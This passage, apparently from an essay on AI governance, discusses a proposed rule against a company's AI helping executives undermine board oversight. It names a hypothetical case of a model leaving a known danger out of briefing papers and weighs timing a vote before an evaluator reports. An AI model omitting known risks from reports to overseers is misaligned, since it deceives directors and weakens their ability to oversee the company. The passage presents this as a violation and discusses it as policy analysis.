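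It also proposes a rule that a company's AI should not help executives undermine the board's ability to oversee them. The model in the earlier example would break this rule if it left a known danger out of the briefing papers. Predicting a director's objections would be harder to judge, since a conscientious chief executive also prepares for those. The advice to hold the vote a week before the evaluator reports falls between these two cases, and to judge it a model would need to know why the chief executive wanted to move so quickly.

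If a company will not share a model, Forethought wants it at least to save the logs and show them to several trusted outsiders. This would let directors see what the chief executive had asked about them, though it would not give them equally good advice. At most companies, a majority of the board could order this at the next meeting without waiting for a legislature to require it.
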